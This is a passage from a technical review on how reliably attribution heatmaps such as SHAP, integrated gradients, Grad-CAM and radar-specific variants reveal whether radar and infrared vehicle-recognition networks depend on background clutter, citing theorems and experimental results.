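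The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. A black baseline meets this condition for grass at 0.30. Second, the family of possible networks must be rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it that has two pieces. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so even moderately large ones qualify.

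The proof constructs networks that share an attribution but behave differently. In the two-feature example, $g$ can follow any curve between 0.25 and 0.35, and the attribution $\phi$ can take any value. Setting $g(0)$ to $g(0.30) - \phi$ and drawing a straight line from there to the curve gives a network with exactly that attribution. The curve can be flat or steep inside the range without changing $\phi$, so a reviewer who sees only $\phi$ cannot tell which it is.

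Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray, where the task is to find out whether small changes to the watermark affect the output. Neither a low nor a high attribution shows whether the network is sensitive to the watermark. They also extend the theorem to groups of features, which matters for radar because the background is a large group of pixels.

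The theorem proves that misleading networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them. To test ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of three image collections, which contained handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They varied sampled pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps could identify the pixels that affected the output most. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and LIME all did little better than guessing, although plain gradients and LIME had sometimes done well on tables of data.

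These experiments probably understate how well the maps would work for a reviewer. A single pixel has very little effect on most image classifiers, so ranking pixels by their effect is difficult. A reviewer wants to know about the effect of a whole field of grass, which is easier to assess because the field is larger.

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects whether a network responds to sufficiently small changes. But a network's response to small changes does not determine what it would do on different ground, as network D shows.

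### Simpler networks and direct queries

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that one number per feature should not be expected to capture a highly nonlinear function, so the result may be unsurprising. Its theorems also show similar failures for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, which is a more serious problem for attribution. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together.

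Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that whether an explanation is informative depends on how complex the model can be. An explanation is informative in their sense if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because changing the function in a tiny neighbourhood of one input can produce any gradient there. They become informative once there is a limit on their size and on how fast they can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth.

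Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations remains uninformative for the same rich families of models, so collecting more heatmaps may not help a reviewer. The result may not fully apply to heatmaps, because the proofs are for tabular data and require an explanation to rule out behaviours with certainty, whereas a reviewer might settle for high probability. The proofs do suggest that a developer who can show that a classifier's score varies smoothly has a better case for relying on its heatmaps.

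A different reply is to skip the map and ask the network. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to do this when the question is precise enough. Suppose the score cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of change in a feature. To find out whether the score reaches a size of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values in that range and flag the network if any of them produces such a score. With the starting score set to zero, the method never flags a network that ignores the feature, and it catches one that responds with probability

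$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a feature change of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. If $L$ is 10, passing 90% takes 57 queries. But $L$ is seldom known for a real network, and the number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues put that number at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. At that rate of growth, twenty pixels would take about 200 million queries, and a radar chip has 16,384 pixels.

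A reviewer can avoid most of this computation by testing whether the ground as a whole affects the network's output, which is the reviewer's actual concern. Replacing the grass around the T72 with ground from another site and running the network again takes one query per replacement. The result holds only for the kinds of ground tried, and the edited chip may look unnatural. The test also requires access to the running network, not just its heatmaps.

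### Newer results on SHAP and correlated features

Work since 2025 has mostly strengthened the case against reading too much into attributions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature is not safe to ignore just because its SHAP value is zero on every real data point. SHAP creates unrealistic combinations of features when it fills in absent ones, and the model's output on those combinations can cancel the feature's effect on the real data when the SHAP value is calculated. In the paper's example, a function of two features is defined on data that form a ring. The function clearly depends on the first feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

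They also found that if the analyst first shuffles each column of the data separately, a small average SHAP value does guarantee that discarding the feature will make little difference. For radar chips, this would mean shuffling each pixel across the dataset, leaving scrambled speckle with no vehicle. A network would probably react at least a little to most pixels in such images, so the test would rarely show that background pixels matter little.

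Correlated features create a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and avoid ties. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The evidence is mainly from tabular data, but the mechanism should apply to radar. If the T72s always stand on the same grass, one training run may produce a network that relies on the hull, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on the grass. A map made for one version of a classifier is therefore poor evidence about a retrained version.

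Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which gives a stable ranking with ties. A developer can use this ranking to see which features the dataset makes useful. The ranking would not help a reviewer who has to approve one network, because the average could show hull and grass as equally important when that network uses only the grass.

### Adding a constant to the image

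The choice of baseline causes trouble even when two networks process every chip identically. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights $w$, but each first-layer unit has an adjusted bias, which is the constant it adds to its weighted input. If $m$ is the shift and $b$ the original bias, the adjustment cancels the shift exactly:

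$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

The two networks are identical after this point, so they give the same answer for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy. Their plain gradients and guided backpropagation maps are also identical. But input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produce different maps for the two networks.

For example, a grass pixel with a brightness of 0.30 and a gradient of 2 has an input-times-gradient attribution of 0.60. After the shift, its brightness is −0.70 and its attribution is −1.40, so it appears to count against the T72 class.

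Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was a truly black image, because the shift made that image darker by the same amount. With the same baseline, it failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single value. The adjusted network still cancelled the pattern, but the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They also worked backwards from a drawing of a cat to find a shift that made input times gradient display the cat for a chosen digit.

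Shifting the input does not change an integrated gradients map if the analyst adds the same shift to the baseline, because the difference between image and baseline stays the same. The real problem is undocumented preprocessing. A reviewer who receives a heatmap without the baseline and the preprocessing steps cannot tell whether a blank background means that the grass does not affect the network's output or that someone subtracted the grass's average brightness.

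### Grad-CAM and the part of the image the network cannot use

Grad-CAM needs no baseline, and its values do not add up to a score difference, so the impossibility theorems do not apply to it. Its weakness is that it gives each feature map one averaged weight for the whole grid, even if later layers use the map in one place and not in another.

Suppose a feature map has only two squares. The vehicle square has an activity of 3 and a gradient of 0, and the grass square has an activity of 1 and a gradient of 4, so the score depends only on the grass. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 2 and multiplies each activity by that average, which gives the vehicle 6 and the grass 2. The heatmap would therefore be brightest on the vehicle, which does not affect the score.

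Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this happens in a realistic network. They modified VGG and permanently set to zero the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last convolutional grid. They calculated, working back through the layers, that the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row photograph (24% of the image) could not affect the output. The network still named the correct class for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same design with those connections intact.

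They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with an animal in the usable part and another of the same species in the blocked part. One set joined pieces of real photographs, and the other came from an image generator. For each heatmap, they divided the strength of the blocked part by the strength of the whole map, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct result is zero, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49%.

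| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of these methods differ from Grad-CAM only in how they weight each feature map, and all except HiResCAM highlighted the animal that the network could not use. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove, for a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 filters, that Grad-CAM can be expected to give a positive score to any blocked area that isn't black. The problem therefore arises without training, and it remained after training in the VGG experiment.

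HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each activity by the gradient at the same position. In the two-square example, it correctly gives the vehicle 0 and the grass 4. Draelos and Carin introduced the method in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). They prove that, if the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, HiResCAM highlights only positions that raise the class score. LayerCAM also works position by position, according to *On Thin Ice* (2025). Its formula would give zero wherever the gradient is zero, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM.

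The risk also depends on the network's design. Many modern networks average each feature map over the whole grid before the final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps, as Draelos and Carin show. A reviewer of a Grad-CAM map should therefore find out how the classifier's last layers work.

Even HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the last grid, not to pixels. In the blocked network, its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although the network could use all but 24% of it. The lowest working row of the grid lies over image rows 65 to 80, but its values depend on pixels as far down as row 170. Likewise, on a radar chip, a grid position over the hull can depend on the surrounding grass, so a HiResCAM highlight confined to the vehicle does not rule out that the classifier uses the background.

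## What heatmap studies of radar classifiers report

Two studies used heatmaps to test whether networks trained on MSTAR rely on clutter, the ground around the vehicles, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*, Heiligers and Huizing (2018) applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and, according to Shaya, found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a network trained on the same dataset and concluded that it used only target information and that clutter "plays no role".

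Wording explains part of the contrast. Panati and colleagues present their result as a correction to earlier work in which, as they describe it, networks classified the targets solely by clutter. Heiligers and Huizing's finding is milder, because their network depended on clutter in this way for six classes but not for the other four. Still, the same network cannot rely on clutter for six classes and also not rely on it at all.

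### Why the two studies could disagree

Several explanations are possible. Other work on MSTAR makes them plausible, though their application to these two studies is conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that the two networks differed. Li and colleagues measured how much clutter contributed to the class scores of eight networks trained on MSTAR. Clutter's share ranged from 27% in AM-CNN, a small network designed for radar, to 50% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a general image network ten times as large. AM-CNN and ConvNeXt-Tiny each identified more than 97% of the test chips, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference. However, even a 27% share is much more than "no role".

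Preprocessing and starting weights also affect how much a network depends on clutter, so two groups could train the same design on the same chips and get networks that differ in this respect. Li and colleagues report that contrast enhancement, which brightens the vehicle and some points of clutter, made one network less dependent on clutter. They also report that starting ConvNeXt-Tiny from weights learned on photographs, instead of random ones, reduced its dependence on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

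Cropping is a weaker explanation. Some researchers use MSTAR chips 128 pixels wide, while others cut them to 100 pixels, which removes 39% of the area, nearly all of it ground, and leaves the network less clutter to learn from. But Shaya found that class information is spread through the clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle, so a moderately tight crop would probably not remove it.

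The choice of example chips could matter more. If Heiligers and Huizing had looked only at the other four classes, they might have agreed with Panati and colleagues. Li and colleagues found a similar split in A-ConvNet, another radar network. In the four classes where the vehicle stood out least from its surroundings, the vehicle region counted against the correct answer. A few sample maps from other classes would not show this.

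Finally, one or both sets of heatmaps may be wrong. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can spread a highlight from the hull onto the grass, and its averaged gradients can highlight a vehicle that the network does not use. LIME and the common version of SHAP use no gradients, but their agreement with Grad-CAM is weaker evidence than it seems, because LIME and SHAP both hide patches of the image and can share an error, such as one caused by the colour used to fill those patches.

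Li's measurements favour Heiligers and Huizing, because clutter contributed substantially in all eight networks. Panati's network may have been an exception, but three heatmap methods cannot establish that clutter had no effect on it, since a blank area on a heatmap can also come from cancelling effects or an unsuitable baseline.

### Nine methods on six networks

Bauer and colleagues tested how much the choice of attribution method matters. They trained six networks, ranging from very large to very small, on the simulated half of SAMPLE, applied nine methods to each, and evaluated the maps on 400 chips. (They also describe the sample as 20 chips per class, which would make only 200.)

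| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on measured chips |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 134.3 million | 93.8% |
| VGG13 | 129.0 million | 94.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 11.2 million | 93.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7.2 million | 87.3% |
| MnasNet | 0.8 million | 89.5% |
| ShuffleNet | 0.4 million | 91.2% |

The methods included plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, deconvolution, occlusion, feature ablation, Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT distributes the score difference between the chip and a baseline back through the layers, according to how much each unit's output changed. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over several baselines made by adding random noise to the chip.

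Judged by eye, most of the maps were brightest on or near the vehicle. Occlusion gave clean maps, while those from Kernel SHAP and deconvolution were noisy. Larger networks tended to produce cleaner maps. On VGG16, all nine methods highlighted the same bright point at one end of the vehicle in an image chip of an M35 cargo truck.

Bauer and colleagues did not want to depend on such impressions, so they scored the maps on four properties:

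- Faithfulness correlation: software replaces a random set of pixels, records how far the class score falls, and repeats this with other sets. The metric is the correlation between these falls and the total attribution of the replaced pixels.
- Average sensitivity: the typical change in the map when the chip changes slightly. A lower value is better.
- Sparseness: how far the attribution is concentrated in a few pixels. It is 0 for a completely even map and close to 1 if a single pixel has everything.
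- Random logits: how similar the map for the correct class is to the map for a randomly chosen class. A high value is a bad sign, because a map that explains "T72" should differ from one that explains "bulldozer".

With $a_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$ and $x_S$ for the chip with the pixels in set $S$ replaced, the faithfulness correlation is

$$\mu = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\Bigr)$$

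No method was best for every network. Deconvolution appeared faithful only for the two EfficientNets, whereas feature ablation appeared faithful for all six networks. MnasNet got poor faithfulness scores with most methods but did much better with input times gradient. The plain gradient had low faithfulness throughout, even though its maps were sparse, which is desirable. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods and metrics for each network.

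Feature ablation's good result deserves some caution because the method and the faithfulness metric are bound to agree to some extent. Feature ablation replaces small blocks and records the fall in score, and the metric does almost exactly the same with random sets of pixels. If the replacement value is a poor choice for radar, both will have the same error and the correlation will still be high.

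### Where the Sandia maps fell

The same study measured how much the maps concentrated on the vehicle and on its shadow. Bauer and colleagues separated these regions by removing noise from the chip and then picking out pixels that differed from the surrounding clutter. They used four localisation scores. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the map's highest-scoring pixels as the vehicle covers, for example the top 648 for a 648-pixel vehicle, and gives the share that fall on the vehicle. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random pixel on the vehicle has a higher attribution than a random pixel elsewhere. Normalised scanpath saliency rescales the map to an average of zero and then averages it over the vehicle. Information gain compares the map with one made of random numbers.

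VGG16's maps concentrated on the vehicle much more than on the shadow. The difference was smaller in MnasNet's maps, and Bauer and colleagues concluded that VGG16 relies more on the vehicle than MnasNet does. This conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because MnasNet was the network for which most methods had low faithfulness scores. Its maps are therefore poor evidence of what it uses, and their scattered attribution could be noise. The comparison also understates the shadow's role in any map made with a black baseline.

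VGG16 came close to a perfect AUC for the vehicle, but AUC depends only on how the pixels rank by attribution, so a reviewer can learn little from it about the background. If each of the 648 vehicle pixels has an attribution of 0.6 and each of the other 15,736 pixels in the chip has 0.5, the AUC is a perfect 1, although the vehicle has less than 5% of the total attribution. VGG16 had lower scores on the scanpath metrics, which measure something different from AUC.

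The Sandia results do not contradict Heiligers and Huizing either. The published localisation scores cover vehicle and shadow but not clutter. The networks also learned from simulated chips with flat, empty ground, which probably differed little between classes. A network trained on real MSTAR chips has more opportunity to learn features of the grass.

### Heatmap methods designed for radar images

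Several groups have designed methods specifically for radar because ordinary ones produce untidy maps. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Matching CAM*, found that Grad-CAM and two of its relatives highlighted too large an area on MSTAR chips, while two others highlighted only part of the vehicle. Their solution was to multiply each feature map by the radar image itself. They shrink the chip $x$ and enlarge each feature map $A^k$ until both have the same intermediate size. Then they compute

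$$H = \sum_k \alpha_k\,(A^k \odot \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the shrunken chip, $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, and $\alpha_k$ is a weight from one of the existing methods. Every feature map is multiplied by the same chip, so $\tilde{x}$ can be taken outside the sum. The result is an ordinary heatmap multiplied by the picture. Its outlines are sharp because the outlines in the picture are sharp.

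The multiplication also gives more weight to bright areas. In the following made-up example, the network's feature maps respond twice as strongly to the grass and the shadow as to the vehicle.

| Region | Ordinary heatmap | Brightness of the chip | After multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shadow | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The vehicle now has the highest value, although it had the lowest before. Feng and colleagues note that simple image processing could also trace a vehicle's outline, but they did not compare their method with it because, they argue, edge detection has nothing to do with the network. The comparison would have been useful, because if thresholding the chip by brightness gave nearly the same picture, the network would have contributed little to the heatmap.

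*C-RISE* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts RISE, the method that hides many random patches at once. It creates 2,000 masked copies of a chip, filling the hidden parts with a blurred version of the image instead of black. This avoids cutting artificial black holes in the scene, which is an advantage for radar. The network then scores each copy for every class. C-RISE sorts the masks into four groups with similar sets of scores and adds up the masks in each group, weighting each mask by its score for the class in question. It then combines the four group maps, giving more weight to a map that raises the class score when used as a mask on the chip.

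SCC-CAM (SAR clutter characteristics class activation mapping) adds noise until the network makes a mistake. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, chose noise with the same statistical distribution as radar clutter. They increase it in small steps until the predicted class changes, then measure how much the output of each feature map has fallen. If a feature map's output was $a$ on the clean chip and $a'$ at the moment of the change, its weight is based on

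$$\frac{a - a'}{a}$$

Feature maps that lose most of their output count as the most important.

The heatmaps from SCC-CAM differed between networks trained on the same data. For VGG16 and a ten-layer network that Cui designed, the highlight in the last layer was on the vehicle. For ResNet18, it also covered the shadow and nearby ground. All three networks correctly identified between 95% and 99% of the MSTAR test chips. This is another reason to think that two MSTAR studies using different networks could report different highlighted regions and both be correct.

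But the added noise complicates the interpretation. In Cui's example with VGG16, the highlight moved from the clutter to the vehicle as the noise grew, until the network's classification changed. A reviewer wants to know about the clean chip, where more of the highlight was on the clutter.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, extended Feng's method. Before multiplying by the chip, they multiply each position in a feature map by the gradient at that position, with negative gradients set to zero. This corrects a fault of Grad-CAM, because a position with no effect on the score now gets a value of zero. But the later multiplication by brightness still favours the vehicle. Sun and colleagues tested the method on satellite radar images of three kinds of ship and of aircraft. They compared it with five others by looking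 at heatmaps of 14 images, but gave no numerical scores. The new method's heatmaps covered the targets most completely and showed details such as bows, sterns and the pipes on oil tankers.

### Ranking methods by how well they cover the vehicle

Sun and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some images and attributed this to the way radar forms images. They did not test whether the network was using the background. Much of this literature also assumes that it is not. Feng and colleagues consider their method better because it follows the edge of the target, and Zhu and colleagues measure the share of a heatmap's total value inside a box drawn around the vehicle. Some of their results are below. The D7 is a bulldozer and the BTR-60 is an armoured carrier.

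| Method | D7 | BTR-60 | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37.8% | 43.6% | 47.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.3% | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 39.2% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| Score-CAM | 54.3% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| RISE | 64.1% | 10.2% | 37.3% |
| C-RISE | 43.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |

C-RISE has the highest average, by less than one percentage point, and the highest percentage in four of the ten classes, but about half of its heatmap lies outside the box. Zhu and colleagues treat a higher percentage as evidence of a better method. But RISE's 10% for the BTR-60 could mean either that RISE failed or that the network identified the vehicle mainly by its surroundings. The other methods gave much higher percentages, which is some evidence against the second explanation. It is not conclusive, because all six methods explained the same classifier and also disagreed widely about the D7.

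The ranking is circular. A heatmap that covers the vehicle is correct only if the network uses the vehicle, which is what the heatmap was supposed to determine. MSTAR vehicles are in the middle of their chips, so a fixed central rectangle small enough to fit inside every box would score 100%, twice as much as C-RISE, without using a network at all.

Choosing the method whose maps look best can also mislead a reviewer. If a developer tries six methods this way on a classifier that relies on grass, they discard the maps that reveal this reliance, even if everyone acts in good faith.

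Bauer and colleagues avoid the circularity by using localisation to describe the network rather than to grade the method. This requires separate evidence that the maps are faithful, so they measured faithfulness first. A localisation score can also grade a method fairly when the experimenter already knows what the network depends on. For example, if a network was trained only on vehicles against blank backgrounds, there is good reason to expect its maps to fall on the vehicle, although its response to real grass would still need checking.

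Reversing the localisation score to measure reliance on clutter is not straightforward either. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, found that localisation scores are unreliable for classes that cover a large part of an aerial or satellite image. Clutter fills most of a radar chip, so even a meaningless map that spread attribution evenly would place most of it on clutter.

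Many studies do not evaluate their explanations numerically. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 remote-sensing papers that used explanation methods, of which only 16 evaluated the explanations with numerical metrics. In radar target recognition, *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) uses numerical tests to compare networks on accuracy and resistance to noise, but assesses explainability only by displaying and discussing Grad-CAM maps for sample chips. Pannu and Malhi (2020), in *Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images*, describe the purpose of their explanations as "to justify the obtained results", which leaves little room for an explanation that counts against the classifier.

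Explanations can also influence training. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (2023) uses an interpretability metric to choose which examples of known vehicles to reuse when training a network on new vehicles. A misleading explanation would then affect the classifier itself as well as people's opinion of it.

### Testing the highlighted area on the network

The developers of the radar methods also used better tests, which do not require the vehicle's location. A conservation test keeps only the highlighted part of the chip and measures how far the network's confidence falls. An occlusion test removes the highlighted part instead. If a network relied entirely on grass, a map of the grass would pass both tests and a map of the vehicle would fail them. Cui and colleagues state that "target" in their evaluation means the area the method highlights, wherever the vehicle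 is.

Feng and colleagues ran both tests on 2,636 MSTAR chips with AlexNet, an older image network that had reached 98.5% accuracy. They counted any part of the map as highlighted if its value was at least 80% of the map's maximum. A drop of 100% means the network lost all confidence in its original answer.

| Method | Drop after removing the highlight | Drop after keeping only the highlight |
|---|---|---|
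| Ablation-CAM | 49.2% | 58.1% |
| Score-CAM | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 96.5% | 64.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 96.3% | 57.6% |
| Self-Matching CAM | 96.8% | 0.2% |

Taken at face value, the last row is good evidence that AlexNet used the vehicle, because the highlighted area was both necessary and almost sufficient for its answer. But in another experiment in the same paper, Feng and colleagues gave the original network chips on which only the highlighted area remained, and it could not classify them, whichever of the six methods had highlighted the area. They concluded that the network had probably learned "coincident" information unrelated to the target, much as a classifier could learn to tell men from women by the colour of their clothes if all the women in a dataset wore white.

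These results are hard to reconcile, because a network that loses only 0.2% of its confidence should still give the right answer. If the network had learned coincidental features, a heatmap that neatly traced the vehicle was misleading. The network may also have used the vehicle but been unable to cope with chips that were mostly black. Feng and colleagues then trained a second network on chips reduced to the area highlighted by Self-Matching CAM, and it exceeded 95% accuracy on both masked and original chips. The highlighted area therefore contained enough information to identify the vehicles, but this does not show what the first network had used.

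The results depend heavily on how the removed area is filled. Zhu and colleagues repeated the conservation test with noise and with blur in place of black, keeping everything above 25% of the heatmap's maximum. Both versions used the same network, chips and heatmaps. With only C-RISE's highlighted area kept, the network's confidence fell by 67% with noise and by 0.6% with blur. For Grad-CAM, it fell by 70% and 7% respectively. C-RISE itself uses blur, so the blur version may favour it.

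Rankings also change with these settings. C-RISE had the smallest drop in five of the six conservation tests, but in the sixth its drop was 17% and Grad-CAM's was 3%. Zhu and colleagues also added and deleted pixels in order of importance. C-RISE did best in the addition test and Score-CAM in the deletion test, with C-RISE slightly ahead on the combined score.

Klotz and colleagues illustrate the fill problem with an aerial photograph. A network was 90% confident that the image showed farmland. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, its confidence rose to 99%. With most of the image black, its confidence was still 38%. The network was reacting to an image unlike anything in its training data, and the remaining farmland was enough to identify the class. Clutter in a radar chip is similar, since a small patch of grass may give the network as much information as the whole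 field.

Cui and colleagues used black fill on three networks. The table gives the drop in confidence on MSTAR when only the highlight remained.

| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | SCC-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.6% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| ResNet18 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 52.8% |
| Cui's own network | 46.0% | 43.3% | 42.1% |

SCC-CAM did best each time, but the differences between networks are larger than most of the differences between methods. When everything outside SCC-CAM's highlight turned black, the networks lost about half their confidence, either because they also used something outside the highlight or because of the black fill. With VGG16, confidence rose for 17% of the test chips, where the surroundings may have counted against the correct answer.

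A method could do well on the conservation test by highlighting nearly everything, so Cui and colleagues multiply the drop by the highlighted share of the chip. Lower scores are better. A highlight covering 63% of the chip with a drop of 11% scores 6.9%, while one covering 8% with a drop of 30% scores 2.4%. This correction reduced SCC-CAM's average drop for ResNet18 from 52.8% to 13.0%, which suggests that its highlight covered roughly a quarter of the chip. The same calculation gives coverage of about 8% for VGG16 and 4% for Cui's own network.

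The correction is sensible for comparing two maps of the same object, but it penalizes a faithful map of a network that relies on clutter. Such a map may have to cover most of the chip, and the metric would rank it below a small highlight on the vehicle even if the confidence loss for the small highlight were several times as large.

The two confidence tests are most useful together. When either the hull or the grass is enough for the network to classify the target, a map of the hull passes the conservation test perfectly, and only the occlusion test shows that the network has another source of information.

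## Heatmaps for infrared and electro-optical classifiers

There is much less evidence on heatmaps for infrared and visible-light classifiers than for radar classifiers. Radar researchers have run up to nine attribution methods on the same networks and measured how well the maps match the networks' behaviour. For infrared images of military vehicles, the most detailed public study used one attribution method on one video collection, and it was designed to improve a detector rather than to check the maps. Most other work concerns street scenes, road signs or ordinary photographs.

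### What could be spurious in infrared video

A vehicle's apparent temperature in infrared depends on more than its type. The vehicles in the DSIAC videos were driving, so their engines and exhausts were hot. A network could learn to identify a BTR-70, a Soviet armoured personnel carrier, by a hot patch at its rear. Like a radar shadow, the patch comes from the vehicle itself, but it would fade after a few hours with the engine off.

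The desert also cools overnight, so if the crew filmed one vehicle soon after sunset and another before dawn, the brightness of the ground would predict the class. Range could have a similar effect if some classes were missing at some distances, because a distant vehicle covers fewer pixels and may stand on different terrain. Faulty pixels and automatic contrast adjustment can also leave a recognisable mark on every frame of a recording.

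The full collection certainly contains one such feature, because the MT-LB carrier is always beside the D20 field gun and a network could identify the gun by the carrier. The others are guesses based on how infrared cameras work and how the Army made the videos. Nobody seems to have measured how much networks trained on DSIAC depend on these features.

Near-identical frames make all of these features harder to detect. Mital and colleagues report that earlier DSIAC studies typically trained on every tenth frame and tested on the rest, or drew both sets at random. They examined the every-tenth-frame split with principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers that capture the largest differences between images. When plotted, the training and test frames overlapped throughout. With such a split, a heatmap of a test frame is practically a heatmap of a training frame, and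 50 heatmaps from one stretch of video provide little more evidence than one.

Mital's own split used different vehicle orientations for training and testing, which produced separate clusters in the same analysis. This separates the images by vehicle orientation but probably not by background. The vehicles drive in circles, so a single video shows them from every side and can supply both training and test images. A network that recognised each video by its desert background could still score well.

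### Repairing a detector with heatmaps

Mital and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London and the US Army Research Laboratory, used heatmaps to find out why the widely used YOLOv8 detector confused certain vehicles. YOLOv8 draws a box around each object and names its class. They used only night-time infrared frames, taken from one to two kilometres away. The training images showed vehicles within 20 degrees of two opposite orientations, and the test images showed them turned roughly 90 degrees from these.

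The detector's score was its mAP50, a measure that falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. With 9,000 real training images, the smallest version of YOLOv8 scored 90.0%. Adding 9,000 synthetic images, made from 3D vehicle models in a game engine, raised the score to 94.6%. The synthetic vehicles covered the orientations missing from the real training images.

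The detector still mistook an SUV for a BTR-70 in 57 cases and a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle for a BTR-70 in 66. To investigate, the researchers computed Kernel SHAP maps using 1,000 random masks per image. They took 50 test images for which the detector had given a particular answer with high confidence. For each pixel, they counted the images in which its contribution exceeded 40% of the largest contribution in that image. The final map showed only pixels whose count was at least half the highest count.

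This procedure finds recurring features, but it hides less common ones. If the hot engine passes the threshold in 45 images and a wheel in 20, the cut-off is 22.5 and the wheel disappears from the map.

When the detector identified the SUV correctly, the map highlighted the rear of the vehicle. When it misclassified the SUV as a BTR-70, the map highlighted the hot bonnet, which appears in about the same place as a BTR-70's hot exhaust when the BTR-70 faces the other way. The researchers made the synthetic SUV's surface less shiny so that its side and rear looked more like those of the real one. The number of SUVs mistaken for BTR-70s then fell from 57 to 24.

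For the ZSU-23-4, the maps highlighted a hot engine panel at the rear. The researchers darkened this panel on the synthetic vehicle, making the vehicle less realistic, so that the detector would learn to depend on the panel less. They also tried both changes together and repeated the experiment with two larger versions of YOLOv8.

| Training images | Smallest version | Larger version | Largest version |
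|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Real and initial synthetic | 94.6% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| With SUV change | 95.7% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| With ZSU-23-4 change | 95.7% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| With both changes | 96.1% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

### What the gain shows about the maps

The gain from 94.6% to 96.1% is worth having, since it closes more than a quarter of the gap to 100%. It is also some evidence in favour of the maps, because the researchers used them to choose a specific part of one vehicle, and the confusion they had targeted fell by more than half.

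However, the maps were only one guide to the changes. The table of errors had already shown which vehicles the detector confused. Someone who knew that, and that hot engines look bright in infrared, might have chosen the same parts without a map. Making a synthetic SUV look more like a real one could also help for reasons unrelated to the highlighted area.

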